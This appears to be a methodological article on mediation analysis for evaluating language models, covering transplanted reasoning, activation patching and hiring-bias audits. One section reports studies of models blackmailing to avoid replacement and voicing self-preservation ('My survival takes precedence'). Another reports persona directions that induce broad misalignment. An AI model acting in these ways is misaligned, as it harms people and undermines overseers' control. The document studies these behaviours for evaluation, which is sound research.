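Political scientists have developed a survey design that compares a treatment's effect when the researcher fixes a possible mediator with its effect when the mediator is left free. They used it in an experiment in which 1,650 respondents rated profiles of US Supreme Court nominees. Each profile gave the nominee's race, gender, age, religion, work experience and law school rank. For 886 of the respondents, the profiles also gave the nominee's party.

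Respondents who see only that a nominee is Black may guess that the nominee is a Democrat. The researchers could have asked for that guess and controlled for it, but a respondent's own politics may influence both the guess and the rating. Stating the party at random avoids this. The effect of race when the profile states a party is a controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the *eliminated effect*:

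eliminated effect = total effect − controlled direct effect

Among the 583 Democratic respondents, minority nominees got more support than white ones when the profile gave no party. Stating the party removed part of that advantage, most clearly for Black nominees, so assumptions about party help explain the effect of race.

Fixing a feature can also make an effect larger. In a second survey, 1,247 people said whether they would support a strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. They were somewhat less willing to attack a democracy, though the difference was not statistically significant. When respondents were also told that the country wanted the weapons for a regional conflict, the difference more than doubled and became significant.

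Suppose the lab with the retrained chat model uses this design. It runs both versions on 1,000 political questions, first with the ordinary system prompt and then with an added line that forbids the model from describing its own politics, and both versions follow that instruction.

| Invented example | Old model, one-sided | Retrained model, one-sided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system prompt | 18% | 43% | +25 points |
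| Self-description forbidden | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

The eliminated effect is 25 − 5 = 20 points. It is tempting to report that 20 of the 25 points pass through the stated ideology, but two quite different models could produce exactly these four percentages:

| | States an ideology: old → retrained | One-sided when it does | One-sided when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect only | 20% → 70% | 50% → 55% | 10% → 15% |
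| Interaction only | 50% → 50% | 26% → 71% | 10% → 15% |

In the first row, retraining makes the model state an ideology more often, and stating one adds 40 points to the one-sided rate in either version. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. In the second row, both versions state an ideology on the same half of the questions, so there is no indirect effect. Retraining raises the one-sided rate by 45 points in runs with a stated ideology and by 5 points in the others. Stated ideology is therefore a moderator in this row, and forbidding it removes the condition under which retraining does the most harm.

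In the notation used for direct and indirect effects, where M(a) is what the model in arm a would state by itself and 0 means no stated ideology, the eliminated effect is the sum of two averages:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[(Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))) − (Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0))]

The first average is an indirect effect, measured with the retrained model throughout. The second is the interaction, which is how much larger the direct effect is with the old model's own mixture of statements than with no statements.

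The lab could tell the two extremes apart by counting how often each version states an ideology, or by adding a third test in which the prompt requires a statement. In that test, retraining would raise the one-sided rate by 5 points in the first case and by 45 in the second. Most real results will contain some of both, and the design can't separate them without further assumptions. The 20 points are still useful in practice because they measure how much of the harm the lab could remove by forbidding self-description.

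The subtraction assumes that the extra line affects one-sidedness only by stopping the model from stating an ideology. But a model told not to describe its politics may also become more balanced in general. Evaluators can check this more easily than survey researchers can, by finding questions on which neither version ever states an ideology in repeated runs. If the line still changes the answers to those questions, it has some other effect too.

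The lab should keep runs in which a model ignores the line, for the same reason it should keep runs in which a model breaks character. When models don't always follow the line, the eliminated effect usually looks smaller than it is, so a small value may only mean that the instruction was weak. The estimate is also less precise than an ordinary comparison because it combines four groups of runs. With 1,000 independent runs in each group and about 30% of answers one-sided, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the total effect.

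### Rerunning a model with different text

A language model's next word depends only on the text so far and a random draw, so an evaluator can stop a run just before a sentence and rerun it many times from the same text and internal state. Chance then decides which sentence comes next. Comparing the reruns that continue "this is real" with those that continue "this is a test" is therefore close to a randomised experiment on the two sentences. Across whole runs, the earlier reasoning differs too, so the same comparison can't separate its effect from that of the two sentences.

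Evaluators can also create the combination needed to estimate the natural indirect effect by pasting the retrained model's opening sentence into the old model's reply and letting the old model continue.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that never mentioned it, and cut it off after different numbers of sentences. They placed each partial version after the same question without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

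The reasoning can therefore carry the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. But the size of the increase doesn't estimate the indirect effect, because the researchers transplanted only reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer, and some of it would have ended there without a hint. To estimate the indirect effect, an evaluator would transplant a random sample of the reasoning produced after a hint, including cases where the model didn't give the hinted answer. In a comparison of all the reasoning, which avoids this selection, the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often after a hint.

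### Replacing text the model is supposed to use

A developer may ask a model to fill in a checklist before it gives a verdict, so that people can correct the verdict by editing the checklist. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on 12 models and four benchmarks where the intermediate text fully determines the right answer. In one benchmark, the model marks the items of a chemistry rubric true or false and then adds up the grade. The researchers edited the marks and asked for the grade again.

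In about 18 to 23% of cases on three of the benchmarks, the model's original answer matched its own intermediate text, but its new answer didn't match the edited text. An evaluator who looked only at unedited runs would have counted the model as following its checklist in those cases. The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error.

The largest failure came from a capable model, Qwen3-235B, on a task about predicting the output of a short program. Its answer was consistent with its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but consistent both before and after an edit to the trace only 16% of the time. A model that can work out the answer from the program has little need for the trace, and an edited trace contradicts the program, which is still in the model's context. Ignoring the edit may even be sensible, since the model wasn't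 told in the standard prompt that someone might have changed the trace.

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the intermediate text to an external tool that computed the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation. The tool also makes the test easier because the model only has to copy the edited text. The result is useful to a developer who can build the tool into a product, but it doesn't show that the model would rely on an edited checklist when reaching its own verdict. Stronger instructions to trust the edited text helped Qwen3-8B on the chemistry task and hurt it on fact-checking.

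In other systems, replacing the intermediate text has a large effect. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot-control model that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then acts. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success rate. Inserting wrong reasoning after a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. Whether the intermediate text drives behaviour depends on the model and the task, so each evaluation has to test it.

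### Text the model would not have written

A null result from inserted text can be misleading. Macar and colleagues reran the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study with four open models, and tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns or other options. The sentences were handwritten, taken from different models, or taken from the same model in a different context. All three kinds barely changed the blackmail rate.

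The researchers also had the model itself generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The models more often ignored or quickly overrode handwritten sentences. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11.4% of model-generated ones.

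An evaluator who tried only handwritten sentences could easily have concluded that doubt plays no role in blackmail. But a generated sentence chosen because it expresses doubt may also state a change of plan, and the change of plan could be what affects whether the model blackmails. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using several sentences with the same meaning and checking what else they convey.

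When a sentence is deleted, the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the point no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many attempts this took. They compared outcomes only after this.

With this method, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the mix of outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan for blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations.

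That is a reasonable reading of the sentences, but the experiment doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The prompt still told the model about its replacement, which could influence the plan even if the model never mentioned survival. Filtering runs by such statements would be a poor way for an evaluator to find the dangerous ones.

### Changing activity inside the network

A persona or other internal state may not correspond to any single sentence. Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its *activations*, the numbers passed between its layers while it processes text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, credit Vig and colleagues with bringing causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. Vig and colleagues found that gender bias in GPT-2 was concentrated in about 4% of its neurons.

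The researcher usually starts by running the model on two prompts that differ only in the treatment, such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" and "Is there a female nurse in the photo?". The researcher then reruns one prompt, replacing one layer's activations with those from the other prompt. The resulting change in the output is the effect that layer can transmit. The researcher can set the layer's state exactly, which isn't possible with a person's beliefs.

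*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a related method to study emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The differences from four subject areas largely shared a small set of directions.

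| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad-advice training, no intervention | 27.7% |
| The same training with the persona directions removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| No bad-advice training, persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, and adding a random vector of equal size didn't produce misalignment. The average coherence score rose when Nadaf removed the persona directions, so broken text doesn't explain the 0.0% either.

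These controls make it likely that the directions are involved in broad misalignment, but they don't show that training normally works by strengthening a persona. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked training as a whole rather than one path from training to broad misalignment. Adding the directions shows that they are sufficient to cause misalignment, which is the same kind of evidence that Han's assigned lengths provide. All the results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

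The size of a replacement effect is also a poor guide to which fix will work. Zhao and colleagues measured how much replacing the activations of each of six layers in an image-and-text model changed its output, then weakened each layer to see whether bias fell. The correlation between the replacement effects and the changes in bias was only 0.33. Weakening the layer with the second-largest replacement effect barely changed bias. The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only six layers, and weakening the visual layers may have lowered the bias score by making the model answer "no" to everything. A developer should therefore test any proposed fix directly and check that the model keeps its general abilities.

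### When the evaluator can't set the feature

An evaluator who has only logs, or who can't think of an instruction that changes only the feature, has to estimate the direct effect from observed runs. This requires that no unrecorded variable confounds the treatment with the outcome, or the feature with the outcome. Assigning the treatment prevents the first kind of confounding, but the feature and the outcome may still be confounded.

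Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, argues that the second condition almost never holds. In his example, an experiment assigns some calculus students to weekly quizzes. Their grades improve, and the researcher wants to know whether this is because they studied more. Suppose Alexa had quizzes and Siri did not, but both studied for 28 hours. Siri must have had some other reason to study, and probably likes mathematics more. Most people would expect Siri to get the better grade, even though quizzes help.

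A regression that controls for hours relies on the same assumption. Suppose an extra hour of study raises a grade by 1 point, but students who study more also do other useful things, so the regression estimates 2 points per hour. If quizzes lead to 5 extra hours of study, the regression attributes 10 points to studying when the true figure is 5, and it underestimates the direct effect of quizzes by 5 points. In Simonsohn's simulation, a feature appeared to mediate all of an effect when it actually mediated none of it.

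The best reply is to accept that this bias exists and run a sensitivity analysis. A 2010 paper by Imai and colleagues, which is on Simonsohn's reading list, proposes one for mediation. The method varies the assumed correlation between the unexplained part of the feature and the unexplained part of the outcome to find how strong that correlation must be for the estimated indirect effect to fall to zero.

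Example 1 shows the idea with simpler arithmetic. Retraining raised one-sided answers by 25 points and stated ideology from 20% to 70% of runs. Runs with a stated ideology were one-sided 50 points more often. If we no longer assume that this gap is entirely causal, and let *b* be the part that stating an ideology really causes, then

direct effect = 25 − 0.5 × b

If *b* is 50, the direct effect is zero. If *b* is 25, half the gap comes from confounding and the direct effect is 12.5 points. The lab could say that retraining has a direct effect of at least 10 points unless stating an ideology itself adds more than 30 points. The formula assumes that stating an ideology adds the same amount in both versions of the model.

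This reply works for a careful analysis, but not for one that only reports a single indirect effect. A sensitivity analysis can't show how much confounding there actually is. It is also a weaker defence for an evaluator than for a social scientist, because an evaluator can often run the missing experiment.

Recording more confounders helps, but some of them may be effects of the treatment. Suppose retraining makes the model open more replies in an indignant tone, and that this tone leads both to a stated ideology and to one-sidedness. Leaving tone out of the regression biases the estimate, while including it blocks the part of the direct effect that passes through tone. *Sequential g-estimation* deals with this in two steps. In an invented case, retraining affects one-sidedness as follows:

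- Indignant openings become 40 points more common, and each adds 20 points, for a total of 8.
- Stated ideologies become 50 points more common, and each adds 40 points, for a total of 20.
- Everything else lowers the rate by 3 points.

The total effect is 8 + 20 − 3 = 25 points, of which 5 don't pass through stated ideology. A single regression with both tone and ideology would give −3, and the lab might announce that retraining was otherwise slightly beneficial.

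In sequential g-estimation, the analyst fits the same regression but keeps only the estimate for stated ideology, 40 points. The analyst subtracts 40 points from the outcome of every run with a stated ideology, then compares the two arms on this adjusted outcome without controlling for tone. The difference is 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5 points, which is the correct controlled direct effect for runs without a stated ideology. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty from both steps, so the analyst should resample the runs many times and repeat the whole procedure on each resample.

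This method still requires records of every important confounder between feature and outcome. In its simplest form, it also assumes that stating an ideology has the same effect whatever the tone. It can't recover the natural direct and indirect effects, because these generally can't be calculated from observed runs when the treatment changes a confounder.

### A test case from news articles

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, shows how much such an analysis can depend on its assumptions. The study uses 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Three language models labelled the same articles, and a Llama model scored how positively each article treated its topics.

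Chatterjee used the 1,424 articles tagged "Donald Trump" to estimate how the ideology label changes when sentiment toward Trump moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The labels are coded as 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. The proposed mediator is the article's sentiment toward the topic "Politics".

| Who labelled the articles | Total effect | Direct effect | Through "Politics" sentiment |
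|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides experts | +0.135 | +0.124 | +0.011 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on expert labels | +0.158 | +0.141 | +0.017 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.255 | +0.249 | +0.006 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.316 | +0.316 | 0.000 |

The estimate for the experts has an interval from −0.001 to +0.270, so it just misses statistical significance. Chatterjee concludes that sentiment has a causal effect on perceived ideology, that almost none of this effect passes through "Politics" sentiment, and that models without fine-tuning exaggerate the effect.

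The causal claim is doubtful because the study measured the articles' sentiment rather than setting it. A conservative outlet may write warmly about Trump and also favour tax cuts, and readers could label the article from the tax cuts alone. Chatterjee acknowledges that the analysis doesn't control for the outlet, which could confound the relationships among Trump sentiment, "Politics" sentiment and the label. The study reports no sensitivity analysis of how strong this confounding would need to be to explain the result.

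The split into direct and indirect effects has further problems. An author writes about Trump and politics in the same article, so there is no clear reason to treat one sentiment as the cause of the other. The scores also overlap because the software scores people and concepts and then assigns them to topics, so a remark about Trump can probably count toward both "Donald Trump" and "Politics".

Llama's label has the largest association with the sentiment scores, but Llama also produced those scores, so any quirk in how it reads an article could affect both. This can't fully explain the gap between the models and the experts, because GPT-4o-mini's estimate is also nearly twice the experts'. The experts may rely on what they know about an outlet, which would weaken the link between their labels and the text.

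The comparison between annotators is sounder than the causal claim. All four annotators labelled the same articles, so a researcher who replaces expert labels with a model's can expect a different estimate, even if neither estimate is causal. Because three of the annotators were models, Chatterjee could also have run a better experiment by rewriting only the sentences about Trump, making them warmer in one copy and cooler in another, and having each model label both.

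### Choosing a design

| Design | Access needed | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the feature with an instruction in both arms | Ordinary prompts | At least twice as many runs | How much of the effect would remain if we fixed the feature? |
| Rerun from a chosen point, or transplant text | Control over the start of the model's reply or reasoning | Many reruns per sentence | Does this text change what the model does next? |
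| Replace or remove activations | The model's weights | Specialist work, plus tests for damage to other abilities | Can this internal pattern produce or prevent the behaviour? |
| Sequential g-estimation with a sensitivity analysis | Logs with good records of confounders | Few or no new runs | What is the direct effect, if the assumptions hold? |

For most product decisions, the instruction is the best place to start. It works with models that are available only through a company's interface, and it often matches something the developer could deploy. Its results are still useful when the mechanism is unclear, because a developer who can remove 20 of 25 points with a one-line instruction doesn't need to know how much of that reduction is interaction.

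Rerunning from a chosen point is better for questions about a model's stated reasons, such as whether writing "this is only a simulation" leads the model to harmful acts. If a piece of reasoning has 50 sentences, testing each with 100 reruns takes 5,000 runs for that one example. An evaluator can avoid most of these runs by testing only a few sentences chosen in advance. Some companies hide their models' reasoning or don't let users edit it, so outsiders can't use this method on those models.

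Working on activations makes most sense for a developer who wants to change how training affects a model, or who suspects that the model has a persona that never shows in its text. Estimates from logs are a last resort for behaviour that an evaluator can't reproduce in a test. If a plausible amount of confounding would change the conclusion, the evaluator should report bounds instead of a single figure, or report only the total effect.

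## Total and direct effects in discrimination tests

Holding a feature the same for two groups shows how much of the gap between them remains, but it doesn't settle whether the bias is the whole gap or only the remainder. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about wiring in full technical detail 70% of the time when the user signs with a man's name and 60% of the time when the user signs with a woman's. When both users also say they are electricians, the figures are 78% and 75%. The model seems to assign men a higher probability of being electricians. Some evaluators will put the bias at 3 points because the rest of the gap comes from an inference about jobs, while others will put it at 10 because that is the gap between men and women who give only their names.

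### The case for each effect

The argument for the direct effect is that fairness means treating like cases alike. If two people differ in their qualifications as well as their gender, a gap in their outcomes may reflect the qualifications. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Applicants chose a department first, and some departments rejected far more people than others. If women applied more often to the selective ones, the gap could have arisen without any department favouring men. Comparing men and women who applied to the same department is a better test of whether the departments favoured men.

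A total effect can also hide unequal treatment, as with the birth-control pill. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tested how models score CVs in 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected trait. In six of them, the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and left a total effect indistinguishable from zero.

The argument for measuring the total effect is that qualifications can themselves result from discrimination, and holding them equal then leaves that discrimination out of the measurement. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates this with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for internal transfers, which excluded Black employees who could do the jobs but had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. Black and white employees with the same diploma had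 the same chance of a transfer, so a comparison at equal education would have found no discrimination. The Court still found discrimination, because the diploma was unrelated to whether people could do the work.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues report an experiment in which the earlier discrimination came from a language model. They had a model write recommendation letters for fictitious applicants with men's or women's names, and the letters differed in language. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

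| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | A man |
| B | Woman's | A man |
| C | Woman's | A woman |

Comparing A with B gives the direct effect of the name, and comparing A with C gives the total effect. Managers assigned applicants in A a 21% higher wage than applicants in C, but the difference between A and B was not significant. A test of the managers that changed only the name would have missed nearly all of the gap. A company that uses one model to write references or summaries and another to screen them could miss a similar gap if it tested only the screening model this way.

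These arguments correspond roughly to two doctrines in US employment law. *Disparate treatment* means using a protected trait, such as race or sex, in the decision itself. Plečko and Bareinboim connect it to the direct effect through a legal test of whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared better. *Disparate impact* means that a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group. An employer can defend such a rule by showing "business necessity", meaning that the rule is relevant to the job.

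Disparate impact therefore does not exactly match the total effect. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the doctrine can cover direct, indirect and even non-causal routes to a disparity, except those that business necessity justifies. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. According to *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a neutral criterion with an unequal impact is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. These employment rules are only an analogy for a chatbot that answers questions about wiring, but they help an evaluator identify which kind of unfairness a figure measures.

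Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask whether the job is a fact about the person or a guess by the model. In *Griggs*, the diploma was a fact. Whether an employer may act on such a fact is a real question about relevance, and it can be worth measuring the paths separately. In the chatbot test, the prompt contained only a name:

name → guessed job → answer

Two users who send the same words under different names are comparable, so even someone who cares only about the direct effect should count the full 10 points. Guessing a user's job from their name is what economists call statistical discrimination, which Bohren and colleagues class as direct. Subtracting the part due to guessed jobs hides bias. The same applies when a model guesses a user's politics from a name or a home town. The 3 points are still useful for measuring something else, how the model treats people who have told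 it their job.

### The Standard Fairness Model

The *Standard Fairness Model* is a template for drawing these paths when an evaluator doesn't know the full causal graph. It has four parts: a protected trait X, an outcome Y, a set of mediators W and a set of confounders Z. Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, apply it to a model's ratings of speakers in US presidential debates. Here X is the speaker's party, although US employment law doesn't generally protect party membership, and Y is the rating. The template allows three kinds of path:

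- direct: party → rating
- indirect: party → clarity of the argument → rating
- spurious: party ← temperament → rating

The spurious path is ordinary confounding. It would exist if, say, combative people tended to join one party and the model rated combative speakers lower.

Jenny and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read 150 excerpts and rate the speakers on many attributes, such as clarity and respectfulness, and on how well they argued. Democrats scored higher on average. The correlation between party and score ranged from 0.17, when the model judged whether the arguments improved the debate, to 0.47, when it judged their quality.

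To look for the paths, the researchers built a network from partial correlations, which measure how closely two attributes go together once a third is held constant. The dependence of attribute *i* on attribute *j* is

D(i, j) = average over k of [correlation of i and k − partial correlation of i and k given j]

so *j* gets a high value if holding it constant weakens many of *i*'s correlations. The strongest links didn't include one from party to score. Jenny and colleagues take this as a sign that the raw correlation exaggerates direct bias, and that other attributes account for at least part of the gap.

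The network is weak evidence for that. It shows only the strongest links, so it could omit a smaller direct effect. The more serious problem is that the same model rated the mediators. If GPT-3.5 rates an argument as less clear because a Republican makes it, the bias enters through the clarity rating, and the analysis classes it as indirect. The researchers also raised and lowered individual attribute ratings in the prompt to see whether the score followed, and the results were similar to the network's. But they didn't change the speaker's party. Giving the model the same speech under different party labels would test the direct path, although the model might recognise a famous debate from its training data.

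The template is still useful as a checklist, although Jenny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows all the mediators or confounders in a language model's decision. An evaluator who assigns the trait at random removes the spurious path without knowing the confounders, Z, and can then focus on how to handle the mediators, W.

### A group alone, then a group with an occupation

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) assigned both the group and the occupation. They took 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations and added either "For reference, I'm a woman" or a longer version such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". Other versions varied race, income, age and education. They ran three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, five times on each question, which gave 10,000 responses per group for each model.

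The researchers measured bias both inside the network and in its output. Inside the network, they found a direction in the activations that separated statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from statements by beginners. A prompt's "expertise score" is how far its activations lie along that direction. For the output, they averaged the scores from two readability formulas, which are based on word length, sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Adding the expertise direction to the activations raised the reading level of the responses, which suggests that the internal score can affect what users receive.

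| | Group alone | Occupation added |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise score | Varied between groups, including by income | Gaps usually shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often grew in Gemma-2-9B |
| Reading level of the response | Hardly varied by race or gender; lower for low-income users | Gaps generally shrank |

Stating the occupation therefore usually reduced the gap, but it can't be relied on to do so in every model. The findings on income are the strongest. Fuentes and Mueller also describe differences in expertise score by race and gender, but according to the caption for the same results, neither is significant. An answer at a lower reading level isn't necessarily worse, since some people would prefer plainer text.

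In a second test, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job from 111 CVs, each shown with names suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Hiring rates in the four groups differed by at most 3.6 percentage points (four CVs) in any model. The difference was not significant, but the confidence intervals on the Gemma rates were roughly 7 to 9 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap. Adding the expertise direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%.

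Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate bias, because the internal signals that affect hiring differ between groups even when hiring rates don't. The results in their appendix weaken this conclusion for hiring, because the internal scores don't differ significantly between groups either. The conclusion is better supported for the work questions, but even there an internal difference is a reason to test more outputs rather than a harm in itself.

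The version that better matches real use depends on the product. The version with an occupation is closer for a hiring tool, because CVs list jobs, and for an assistant that receives each user's job title from an employer. Many users of a general chatbot never mention their job, and if they reveal their gender or income in passing, the version with the group alone is closer. But even in that version, the question can hint at the occupation, because someone who asks how to reverse a linked list is probably a programmer. When the researchers combined a group with an occupation, they always chose an occupation relevant to the question, so the results don't cover a nurse who asks about code.

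### What a name-only CV test measures

CV tests that change only the name keep education, past jobs and all other wording the same. They therefore measure the direct effect of the name, including the effect of anything else it suggests, such as class or age. This effect is well defined and easy to measure, but it is only one of the effects an evaluator could choose to measure.

A test that changes only the applicant's name can miss differences in how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. If the tool deletes names and pronouns before the model reads an application, the test would find no effect, since the model never sees the name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, and the differences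 in selection rates between groups hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a different figure:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 45% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold for concern under the federal "four-fifths rule". This ratio reflects every source of disparity, including differences in who applied, so it can't show whether the model caused the disparity. It also depends on the cutoff. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only applicants with the top rating of 5 as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants. With a cutoff of 4 the order reversed, and with a cutoff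 of 3 the rates were nearly equal, although the estimates were imprecise.

Yu and colleagues tried to measure the paths separately. They generated about 61,000 CVs in which education, experience, name and home state vary with gender and race as they do in the US population. They then split the total effect into a direct part, a part through qualifications and a part through "proxies", meaning names and states. This is closer to the legal question than a name-only test. They report direct discrimination in 49 of the 80 cases where no photo revealed the applicant's group. But if a CV doesn't state the applicant's gender, the model can infer it only from something else on the CV, most obviously the name. The "direct" part may therefore be an effect of names that they failed to capture, perhaps because they grouped rare categories together.

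*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest name-only audit of 2026, found that the direct effect has changed direction. Each of fourteen models received 24,024 pairs of applications, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two applications in a pair were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview.

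| Model | Gap in "yes" answers (positive favours white-coded names) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" only for the white-coded name in 953 pairs and only for the Black-coded name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, and seven still did after correcting for the fact that fourteen models were tested.

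The reversal in these models is well supported, but only one of the fourteen dates from 2023, so the audit can't show that models from that year generally favoured white applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that later safety training caused the change, but the audit didn't test this explanation. A gap near zero also doesn't mean that Black and white applicants would be selected at the same rate, because real applicants don't come in pairs with identical CVs.

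### When the test moves the result as much as the name

Audits of similar models have disagreed about which groups they favour. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question explains this. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. The new study made 40,726 requests to five recent models, mostly about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications.

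The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in acceptances between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with an interval of less than half a point either way. The order of the applications did matter. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference between these effects includes zero, so the data don't show that order mattered more than the applicant's group. Evaluators can control for order by rotating the applications so that each group appears equally often in each position.

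Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions, Black names began to score about 0.4 points lower than white names on the 1-to-5 scale. But the schedule for that part of the test had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap nearly disappeared. Even a test that changes only the name can be confounded unless every name appears on the same set of CVs.

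Side-by-side rankings of otherwise identical applications were uninformative. The models gave all four the same rank, whether the applications differed in the race suggested by the name or only in a hobby. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness. Rankings were informative when the applications varied in quality and the comparison between groups was less obvious.

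Results can also depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested CVs with Indian names and found no overall difference in scores by name, though some combinations of model and job did show one. It also found that models gave unequal weight to the required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model when they gave scores, but in only 15 when they gave yes-or-no decisions. A test should therefore use the form of output that the employer will act on.

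### What 10 points and 3 points support

In the wiring example, the lab has two gaps and can calculate a third figure from them.

| Figure | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, name alone | Among users who give only a name, women get detailed answers less often | Women who say they are electricians face a gap this large |
| 3 points, occupation stated | Self-declared electricians still get different treatment by name | The model's bias is only 3 points |
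| 7 points, the difference | Stating this occupation removes most of the gap | Guesses about occupation cause 7 points of the gap |

The last of these is the eliminated effect from the experiment on Supreme Court nominees, and it has the same weakness. Saying "I'm an electrician" raises the rate for everybody, which leaves less room for a gap. The lab could check this by having both users say they are florists. This also tells the model their job, so if guesses about jobs explain the 7 points, the gap should shrink here too. If it stays near 10 points, something else explains the 7.

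The gap that users meet depends on how many of them state an occupation. If 40% of men and 40% of women do, it is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 points

This assumes that people who state a job ask the same kinds of questions as those who don't, and that the model treats people in other jobs as it treats electricians.

It also assumes that men and women mention their jobs equally often. If 60% of men mention them but only 20% of women do, men get a detailed answer 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 78 = 74.8% of the time, and women 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63% of the time. The gap is then 11.8 points, larger than either gap in the test, because men more often supply the detail that improves the answer. Part of this gap comes from users' habits rather than the model's treatment of names, so a name-only test would not detect that part. The developer can still reduce the gap by having the product ask every user for their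 occupation before answering. If everyone replied, the gap would fall to 3 points under the same assumptions.
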